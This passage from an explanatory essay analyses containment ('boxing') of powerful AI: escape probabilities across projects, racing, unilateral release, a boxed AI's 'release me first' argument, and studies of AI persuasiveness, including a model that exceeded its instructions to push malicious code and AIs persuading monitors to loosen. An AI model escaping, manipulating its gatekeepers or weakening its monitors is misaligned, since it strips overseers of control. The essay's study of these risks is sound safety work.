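Using the AI less also lowers the total risk. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) calculated that about 30 independent safeguards would reduce the risk to 4.2 per cent even if each failed 90 per cent of the time. But Turchin noted that the overall risk also depends on how many such boxes exist and how often people use them. Ten boxes, each with a 4.2 per cent risk, have about a 35 per cent chance of at least one failure.

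Turchin therefore suggested asking a powerful AI only a limited number of questions. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, people can ask 1,000 questions and have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. They would not need perfect safety, because some of the hardest problems, such as ageing, might take only a modest number of answers to solve.

The limit on questions has to apply to all projects combined. If ten projects each ask 1,000 questions, the chance of no disaster falls from 90 per cent to 37 per cent. To keep it at 90 per cent, they would have to share 1,000 questions between them, so rivals would have to agree on 100 each and trust one another to stop there. Turchin doubted that containment could survive mass use, and expected any system to break eventually if millions of AIs ran for many years.

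The calculation also assumes that every question is equally risky. An AI that wanted to escape could answer 999 questions honestly and save its one attempt for the most promising moment. Limiting the number of questions would still help by giving the AI fewer moments to choose from, but the risk would not fall in proportion to the number of questions.

### When the number of projects and the risk affect each other

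The formula treats n and p as fixed, but Sotala noticed that successful containment can increase n, because other projects have time to catch up while the first AIs are contained. Suppose one project holds its AI safely for five years, and one new rival starts up at the beginning of each year after the first. Together they run for 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 project-years. At 2 per cent per project-year, the chance of at least one escape is 26 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for the first project alone.

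Turchin makes the related point that a well-boxed AI can't prevent a badly boxed one from escaping elsewhere, so good boxing gives an advantage to less careful projects. This is not a good reason to box badly, because the leading project would only be exchanging a later risk at another laboratory for an earlier one at its own. But it does mean that a box delays the risk, and that the value of the delay depends on what people do in that time.

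In Sotala's model, n stays small if the crucial idea is hard to discover, if few organisations can afford the hardware, or if regulation restricts who may build such systems. It is harder to say whether deliberately keeping n small would be safer overall, because that also depends on how much the projects race each other and on which projects remain.

The value of p might also change as the number of projects grows. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argued that an AI with a rival may have reason to act early. If it waits until it is well prepared, another AI may act first and shut it out. It could therefore prefer a poor chance of success now to a worse one later.

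In the earlier example of an AI deciding whether to escape, staying in the box was worth 0.5 to it, freedom 0.9 and getting caught 0, so it needed a better than 56 per cent chance of success. If a rival's progress cuts the value of staying to 0.2, a chance above 22 per cent is enough. If the rival also cuts the value of freedom to 0.6, the AI needs a chance above 33 per cent. Rivals affect the AI's decision in this way only if it knows or suspects that they exist, which is one more reason to restrict what information gets into the box.

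More attempts don't necessarily mean more escapes, because a hasty attempt is more likely to fail, and keepers who notice the failure may strengthen the box before a better attempt comes. But if rivalry did raise p from 2 to 3 per cent, the yearly chance of at least one escape among ten projects would rise from 18 to 26 per cent.

### Many boxes on purpose

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes isolating several very different superintelligences in separate boxes and having them check one another. None could talk to people, so there would be no gatekeeper to persuade. Each could submit a proof that it is aligned, and the others would separately judge whether the proof is correct. A system would get out only if it had a high reputation for correct judgements and several other systems with high reputations approved.

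Negozio compares this to a teacher whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The teacher separates them and asks each which tyre it was. Honest students will agree, while liars who haven't prepared probably won't. Similarly, the superintelligences that consistently agree should be the honest ones.

The mathematical result depends on assuming that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time. That is a strong assumption when the only verdicts are "valid" and "invalid", because liars can then match each other as easily as Bostrom's oracles could on a yes-or-no question.

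Negozio leaves open how to build the boxes and accepts that keeping many superintelligences raises the risk that at least one escapes. If each of 20 independent boxes had a 2 per cent chance of an escape within a year, the chance of at least one escape in that year would be 33 per cent. The paper notes that the risk is greater when the systems differ significantly from each other, as one would expect if different systems share fewer faults. The checking works only if the systems differ, because similar ones could agree on the same mistake, so making them more alike to reduce the risk of an escape would also make their agreement less reliable.

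## Release by choice, racing, and whether fewer projects would be safer

More projects mean more chances of an escape, even if each one guards its AI as carefully as it would with no rivals. But a project with rivals might also test its AI less thoroughly, or release it on purpose before a competitor releases its own. Each new project would then also raise the risk at all the others.

### Why a project might open its own box

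Sotala gives five reasons why people might release a powerful AI voluntarily. The most obvious is money. A business might run better with an AI in charge, and a company that makes its AI wait for human approval could lose to one that doesn't. Fear of an expensive malfunction may hold back established companies, but Sotala expects start-ups to take the risk. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch, yet traders still trust algorithms with enormous sums.

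Criminals or terrorists might free an AI to use it. Other people might free one because they think confinement is wrong or have come to see the AI as something like their child. Researchers might release their AI because they are confident that it is too weak to do harm or that it shares human values. Someone who is dying or losing a war might prefer the small chance that a freed AI would rescue them to near-certain death.

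Rivalry strengthens the commercial motive. It can also create desperation, for example in a company close to bankruptcy or a government that expects its enemy to have superintelligence within months. It affects confidence less directly, by giving a hurried team less time to look for problems and more reason to hope there are none. Crime and ethical conviction have little to do with competition and depend more on how many people can open a box, a number that also rises with the number of projects.

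Sotala adds that a box can stop mattering even if nobody opens it. If an AI's advice has always been good, staff may begin to follow it automatically, partly because nobody will blame them for doing so. Competition would probably speed this up, since checking advice takes time.

### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise.

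A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous. That costs it ε/n. No team can do better by changing its own safety level when the gain and the cost are equal:

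s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

with s capped at 1. When µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little, high enmity (µ = 1, e = 1): 2 teams | Same: 5 teams | Skill matters a lot, lower enmity (µ = 5, e = 0.5): 2 teams | Same: 5 teams |
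|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

The percentages are the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas. Knowledge raises that chance in both settings. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows, and the runner-up is usually closer behind when there are more teams.

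In one case in the table, more teams are safer. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. If capability matters enough, a weak team is unlikely to beat four others, so the winner is more often a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

The model counts only the winner's AI, so the rise from 50 to 80 per cent comes entirely from how teams behave. Any later escapes from the losing teams' boxes would add to it. But teams in the model choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other, whereas real companies can.

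In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at every moment. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back, and if it is high enough, only holding back is stable.

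In this model secrecy is harmful. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break a mutual slowdown. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safer because their teams could use information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use information to detect cheating and respond, which seems closer to how companies behave over several years.

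*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead rivals to hold back, with two countries agreeing to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both models have only two players, so they can't show whether rivals would still hold back with three or ten players.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, varies the number of labs. In the model, each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates AI engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from another group's scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and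 are not forecasts.

Adding labs makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. (The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no speed limit, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race.)

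Gan also found that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research at once, because none could get ahead. But people outside the labs could read it too. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, worried about a world in which a very large number of people can build an unsafe AI before anyone can build a safe one. Publication might therefore slow existing projects while leading to many new ones.

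Experiments give these models only modest support. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a two-player race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but raised the chance that the winner would lose everything. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. In later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so, and tended to do so more when they were behind.

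In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a version of the game with two to five players. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but were poor at working out what their choices would earn, so their play is weak evidence of what a company would do. Overall, the evidence that people respond to a reckless rival is better than the evidence that having more rivals makes them reckless.

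### The most optimistic judge decides

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. It also notes that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. That disagreement alone can cause a bad release, even without a race.

Suppose several projects hold similar AIs and want only what is best for everyone. Each will release its AI if it judges that the release would do more good than harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such groups will act too often. When any member can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for the group. The more members there are, the more the most optimistic one is likely to overestimate the value of acting.

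In their model, the action has a true value V, and each agent's estimate is V plus a random error. If V is negative, each agent wrongly judges it positive with probability p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that the error is at most x. The chance that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

which has the same form as the formula for escapes. Let release have a true value of −1, and let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each project then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly favouring release.

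| Projects able to act alone | Chance that at least one releases its AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Nobody in this example is greedy, hurried or biased. A real boxed AI that wanted to get out would also try to make its keepers more optimistic. If the AIs raised every estimate by half a standard deviation, the chance that at least one of five projects releases its AI would rise from 58 to 84 per cent.

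Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who introduced a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have brought rabbits over, but only one had to think it was a good idea for the country to end up with a plague of them.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The agents can pool their evidence, although they may still disagree afterwards. They can also vote and respect the result. With five projects in the example above, a majority would wrongly favour release only 3 per cent of the time. Agents who can't communicate can reason that their own decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, and so set themselves a higher bar. In one version of the model with four agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 1 instead of above 0. In the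 example, that would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 50 to 9 per cent.

Scientists have shown this sort of restraint before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could meet to discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference the following February produced guidelines.

The curse also works in reverse. If everyone has to consent, the most pessimistic judge decides, and a safe AI may stay in its box for too long. People can correct that mistake later, whereas they may be unable to recapture a dangerous AI, so a bias towards keeping the box shut is probably better. But Bostrom and colleagues accept that a rule of deferring to the group might have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, and it could also discourage an employee from revealing that a project's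 box is unsafe.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that institutions usually limit the damage the curse does. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does little harm, because later trials are meant to catch side effects. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI belonged in all three categories. Once someone releases a superintelligence, there may be no later stage, like a drug trial, at which anyone can stop it.

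### "Release me first"

A boxed AI could exploit these worries by telling its gatekeeper that a rival will soon release a worse system, that the first AI out will decide everyone's future, and that letting it out now is therefore the safest choice. The argument appeals to the gatekeeper's concern for safety, so it could work on people who would never accept a bribe.

The gatekeeper would need to know whether this AI is aligned, whether a rival's AI really will cause a disaster, and whether this one could prevent it. Let a be the chance that the AI in the box is aligned. Let r be the chance of a disaster from a rival's AI if this one stays in, and let d be the chance that this one, if aligned and free, would prevent that disaster. Assume that freeing a misaligned AI is always disastrous. Waiting then has a risk of r, while releasing has a risk of

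(1 − a) + a·r·(1 − d)

because either the released AI is misaligned, or it is aligned and fails to stop the rival's. Release is safer only if

(1 − a)(1 − r) < a·r·d.

If d is 50 per cent, the gatekeeper has to be more than 82 per cent sure that the AI is aligned when r is 30 per cent, and about 95 per cent sure when r is only 10 per cent. Even if an aligned AI were certain to stop the rival's AI, releasing the boxed AI would make sense only if its chance of being misaligned were lower than the chance of the rival's AI causing a disaster.

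The AI's request for release does nothing to establish that it is aligned. An aligned AI might make the argument because it is true, but a misaligned one would make it because it might work. If both are equally likely to make it, hearing it should not change the gatekeeper's estimate of the chance that the AI is aligned. The argument may even be evidence of misalignment. Suppose the gatekeeper starts at 50 per cent and thinks that an aligned AI would argue for release 40 per cent of the time and a misaligned one 80 per cent of the time. After hearing the argument, the gatekeeper should put the chance that the AI is aligned at 33 per cent.

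The AI is also an unreliable source of information about the rival. In a properly sealed box, it could know only what its keepers had told it about other projects. If it knew a competitor's release date without being told, that would mainly show the keepers that the box was not sealed. The argument also omits alternatives to release. The keepers could check the AI's claim from outside, and evidence strong enough to justify releasing an AI would probably also be strong enough to show to the rival or to a government.

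The argument for releasing an AI before a rival releases theirs is also partly circular, because the rival's gatekeeper may be hearing the same argument about this project. If each opens the box for fear that the other will, the argument has created the danger. Suppose ten gatekeepers all accept it, each with a justified 90 per cent confidence that their own AI is aligned. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten AIs are aligned is only about 35 per cent.

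The argument might still be sound in some cases. A project with a reliable test for alignment and good information about a reckless rival might be right to act first. But the people in charge could then reach that conclusion from their own evidence, without the AI persuading them.

### One project or many

If rivals make carelessness and hasty release more likely, merging projects could reduce that risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging groups to merge. The research organisation Forethought was more sceptical in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Forethought called the overall effect of centralising very unclear, and its best guess was that it would do more harm than good.

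Forethought agreed that a single Western project would face less pressure from other Western companies. It thought the difference might be small, because governments can regulate several companies and because companies sometimes compete to look safer. Companies also have reason to scrutinise each other's systems. China might also respond to a merged American project by speeding up, and a project created to beat China would find it politically hard to pause at a critical moment.

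Its main objection was that a single project would make it easier for a small group to give the AI secret loyalties and use it to seize control of the country. Such a project would be closely tied to the US government and have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. The loss of outside experts also matters for boxing, because the staff of a project that nobody else can inspect could run an insecure box for years without realizing it.

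A reader replied that the essay had left out the simplest argument for fewer projects. Building an AGI is like drawing from a pool of possible AIs, some aligned and some not, so more projects mean more draws. The formula for escapes therefore applies to what people build as well as to whether it gets out. The reader thought one bad draw would do more harm than a good one could undo, because it is easier to kill or threaten people than to protect them. Having an aligned AI three months before someone else builds a misaligned one might therefore help very little.

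The same reader applied this reasoning to theft. If hackers had a 50 per cent chance of stealing an AI from one large project but a 33 per cent chance with each of three smaller ones, they would have a 70 per cent chance of stealing from at least one of the three. Forethought had expected a single project to be harder to steal from but also a more tempting target, and thought it unclear which effect would be larger.

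A defender of having several projects answered that one good project might save the rest. It could find and share a reliable way to align AI, or prove by experiment that ordinary training produces dangerous systems. The defender accepted that this might stop being true once AI could design world-ending weapons, and later said that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

Much of the disagreement depends on what happens after an escape. The table assumes that a project's AI can't help contain its own escape, but other projects might stop it.

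| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe if no escaped AI can be stopped (illustrative) | Chance if other projects stop half of them (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| One project, 2% risk of an escape | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| One careless project, 6% risk | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Five projects, 2% risk each | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| Five racing projects, 4% risk each | 18.5% | 9.6% |

If every escape is a catastrophe, five projects at 2 per cent each are more dangerous than even the careless single project. If the other projects can stop half of all escapes, the five are safer than the careless project but still more dangerous than the careful one. The five would be about as safe as the careful project if the others could stop about 80 per cent of escapes.

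The reader who described the pool assumed something close to the middle column. Forethought's essay doesn't settle the question, but its concern about power rests partly on the view that misaligned AI is a smaller danger. The essay puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many people's estimates, and acknowledges that a higher figure could change its conclusion.

Sources disagree about whether other AIs could stop one that escaped. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* (2025), a blog post on artificial superintelligence, accepts that competing labs increase the risk but suggests that "The only defense against AI is more AI." Sotala was doubtful about playing AIs against each other, because humans could be harmed in the conflict and superintelligent systems would be more likely to manipulate us than we would be to manipulate them.

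*“Redundant” AI alignment*, also a blog post, models the question simply. Several AIs have different capabilities, and each has a small chance of going out of control. The others shut it down if their combined strength exceeds its own. Adding more AIs gives no protection if they can't cooperate, because then only the strongest matters, but it helps a great deal if they cooperate well and are similar in strength. Under the post's assumptions, which include an average 5 per cent chance that any given AI goes wrong, the chance of catastrophe is very probably below 15 per cent with ten AIs and below 1 per cent with 200. But after years of uneven progress, it could easily exceed 10 per cent even with 200.

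In the model, all these AIs are free to act. An AI in a sealed box can't hunt down another one on the internet, although it might advise people who do. Some projects would have to release their AIs for defence, so this argument for having many projects is also an argument against keeping all the AIs boxed.

Rivalry between AIs might make early escapes easier to survive. Sotala suggests that the risk of being overtaken may push an AI to act early. In a scenario that follows from this, called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers have systems that are misaligned but not yet very capable. Several break out, and people eventually contain them. Sotala still counts this as a catastrophe, which could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave institutions too disrupted to deal with the next escape. A failed attempt could be a useful warning, but only if it did much less damage.

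Forethought believed that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects. Among other options, it suggested a central project limited to training and safety-testing the most advanced models, which would share slightly weaker ones with private companies to adapt and sell. There would be only one box for the most dangerous systems, and no single company would control all the uses. In a later note, a writer for Forethought tentatively favoured a joint project between governments, which the organisation explored further in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Such a project would reduce the number of boxes without putting one country in charge of the only one left, but its member governments would have to agree on when to open it.

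## How persuasive AI systems have proved to be, 2022 to 2026

Whether a gatekeeper opens the box depends partly on how well the AI can argue. In the games from 2002 to about 2024, a person played the AI. Language models can now hold the conversation themselves, and researchers have measured how much the models change people's opinions, donations and decisions. Most people in these studies had nothing to guard, so the results apply to gatekeepers only indirectly.

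### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was checking whether LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, used discriminatory language. While talking to it, he came to believe that it was sentient. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, calls this persuasion inadvertent, and there is no sign that LaMDA was pursuing a plan.

Lemoine then acted on LaMDA's behalf, inviting a lawyer to represent it and taking his concerns to the staff of a congressional committee. In June 2022 Google put him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality rules. He told his story to the Washington Post and published a conversation in which LaMDA described a fear of being switched off. Google dismissed him in July. It said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his claim and that the evidence did not support it.

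In some ways Lemoine resembles a persuaded gatekeeper. He worked for the company that held the system, he knew it was a language model, and he broke the company's rules for its sake. He lost his job as a result, whereas Tuxedage's gatekeepers risked $750 at most. LaMDA's words also resembled the appeal pinkgothic planned in 2015, when playing an AI that suffered from its confinement. *Artificial Influence* notes that long one-on-one contact may lead to familiarity, which would be hard to avoid for a gatekeeper who works with an AI for months.

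But Lemoine was not guarding LaMDA and had never resolved to keep it in. He published its words, but the system stayed on Google's computers. His colleagues considered the same claim and rejected it, so a rule requiring several people to agree would probably have held. One engineer's change of mind is also too little evidence to estimate how often such things happen.

### Models catch up with human persuaders

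Early controlled studies found little difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), written for Forethought, cites a 2024 Anthropic study in which Claude 3 was about as persuasive as human writers. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis that pooled seven studies and also found models and people about equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely, mostly depending on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

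Three large studies in 2025 gave a clearer picture of how persuasive AI systems are in conversation. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran an online quiz with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them, and the persuader steered them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers chose the answer the model was pushing 67.5 per cent of the time, against 59.9 per cent for the human persuaders. The model was more persuasive with both right and wrong answers, even though quiz takers lost money by getting questions wrong.

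Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. Without them, it was not significantly more persuasive than a person.

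The largest of the three was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the listener mattered much less. The methods that worked made the models include more information, and also made their claims less accurate.

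The last two studies reached different results on whether personal information makes an AI more persuasive, which matters for designing a box. Tuxedage prepared for SoundLogic by studying his opinions and personality, and Chalmers advised keepers to tell an AI nothing about people. If an AI can persuade nearly as well without knowing its listener, that precaution protects less than it seems to. But a gatekeeper's reasons for keeping a box shut may be more personal than someone's view of a tax policy, and neither study tested that.

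### Champion debaters against AI

Unlike these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or compete at it. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The chat typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or one of six AI models. A comparison group chatted about something neutral.

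| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two further sessions studying the AI | 9.7 |
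| AI | None | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each human persuader was, and none scored higher than the AI. Among listeners who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

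The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

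This is some of the best evidence for the old advice to restrict a boxed AI's communication. Keepers could limit the AI to a few dozen words at a time and delay each reply by a minute and a half, and it could still answer many useful questions. These limits would reduce its persuasiveness to about that of a coached champion debater, so it would still not be harmless. The delay would also make little difference if the AI had months to make its case.

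A gatekeeper's instinct for lies would not help much either. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt lied to (correlation 0.05). Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement by deceiving them. The distinction is sound, but listeners who can't tell true claims from false ones can't easily tell whether they are being persuaded or manipulated.

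In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence. Linch thinks this result overstates the AI's advantage, because people may decide quite differently when larger gifts are involved. Letting an AI out of isolation would be a more serious decision than either.

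Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading gives little protection against an AI that can persuade a gatekeeper to release it the same night. Like SoundLogic's later regret, it gives some support to rules that make gatekeepers wait before acting. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure how much of the effect disappears in the first few days, which the designer of such a rule would need to know.

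### Weaker effects outside the laboratory

Persuasion works much less well when the AI has to wait for the subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

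| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Kalla concludes that experiments like these probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. That reasoning doesn't apply to gatekeepers, whose job is to read what the AI writes. If the AI argues openly for its release, the larger effect is more relevant.

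The small effect is reassuring about a different danger, that an AI could slowly win over its keepers while helping them with other work. But a boxed AI's own safety would come up all the time, while an economic policy may not come up often in ordinary chats.

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuaded better than any human, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it and the results would show, but finds no evidence of that. Linch also gives more weight to real-world evidence than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional, such as a salesperson. This estimate includes skills that a 14-minute chat can't measure, such as building a relationship or holding a crowd's attention.

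One field test points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the accounts did better than 98 per cent of users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that the same model wrote for a similar test, the model scored at about the 78th percentile. The two numbers measure different things, but a plausible reason for the gap is that the Reddit accounts lied about who they were. The Reddit study was unethical, as Linch says, and for that reason it may be a better guide to how persuasive a hostile AI would be than ethical experiments are.

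A model has also tried to persuade someone who really was guarding something. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AISI, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that summer in which a model went beyond its instructions. Among other things, it tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Maintainers decide what goes into a project, so this one was a kind of gatekeeper. The developer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But maintainers routinely turn down bad code, and a single refusal, like a single release, is a poor guide to how gatekeepers usually respond.

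### Tests closer to a gatekeeper's job

A controlled experiment based on Yudkowsky's games would have a language model play the boxed AI against people determined to refuse. The closest study so far is *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), which measured decisions rather than opinions. In it, 120 people made choices in four scenarios with help from a model that had a hidden goal. The model steered them to the choice that served that goal 65.4 per cent of the time.

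Wachowiak and colleagues then added a "warden", a second model that monitored the conversation and privately warned the person when it detected manipulation. The person could ignore the warnings. The first model's success rate fell to 30.4 per cent. The warden also made people less receptive to honest help, but only by 8.6 percentage points.

They also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, in which models took every part, across 14 scenarios that included hiring, voting and access to files. The hostile model succeeded in 34.7 per cent of the conversations without a warden and 12.3 per cent of those with one. Wardens helped even when they were much weaker than the model they watched. This is encouraging for boxing, because people who hold a new and powerful AI will seldom have an equally capable one they trust.

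The table uses these results to put numbers on the earlier point about how many gatekeepers must agree. It assumes that an AI would succeed with gatekeepers as often as the model did with these 120 people, and that each gatekeeper's decision would be independent of the others'.

| Arrangement | Chance of release without a warden (illustrative) | With a warden (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 65% | 30% |
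| Three gatekeepers, any of whom can open the box | 96% | 66% |
| Three gatekeepers, all of whom must agree | 28% | 3% |

Real gatekeepers should do much better than this, because the people in the study had no rule to uphold and no reason to suspect their assistant. Comparing the rows is more useful than looking at any single number. Requiring three people to agree helps about as much as adding a warden to one person, and doing both helps far more than either alone. Treating the gatekeepers as independent is optimistic, however, because an argument that works on one may well work on a colleague with the same training.

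A warden only advises, but developers also use models as monitors that approve or block another AI's actions with no person involved. Although a monitor can't get bored or lonely, *Evaluating AI Agent Persuasion of Safety Monitors* points out that an AI may be able to persuade it to approve an action that the monitor's policy forbids.

*Are You Sure?* (2026) tested how easily an AI agent could deceive 303 people, and found that susceptibility was widespread. One mental failing it identifies is concentrating so hard on the task that everything else goes unnoticed. It recommends warnings that interrupt the person's work, combined with checks that take little effort. A human guarding an AI needs such warnings too, and would soon stop verifying suspicious statements if each check took an hour.

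An AI also has to be willing to make the argument. The research organisation FAR.AI tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things when a user asks them to. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for undermining human control 15 to 20 per cent of the time, while earlier models almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every persuasion request. So all three would usually argue the case if someone asked. Refusals in a test like this are weak evidence about whether a model would do so unasked, for its own ends.

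FAR.AI has also studied the danger inside AI companies. *Persuasion Undermining Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) considers any communication by an AI that could influence people in ways that weaken the development, containment, oversight or governance of AI. This covers much more than asking to be let out. For example, an AI could convince an engineer that one of the monitors watching it raises too many false alarms and should be less sensitive. The engineer would not have released the AI and might not have broken any rule, but a later technical escape would be easier.

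Levy, Yang and Pelrine asked selected researchers to estimate the risk of several such scenarios. The researchers differed widely on which were the most dangerous, partly because they disagreed about how effective AI persuasion is. More opinion surveys are unlikely to settle that question, since experts also lack the evidence to answer it.

### From a changed opinion to an opened box

Moving someone's view on a policy question by 13 points is far from getting a trained person to break a rule. Suppose a gatekeeper's willingness to open the box started at 5 on the same 0-to-100 scale, and the gatekeeper would open it only above 50. An average shift of 13 points would leave most gatekeepers at about 18, well below 50.

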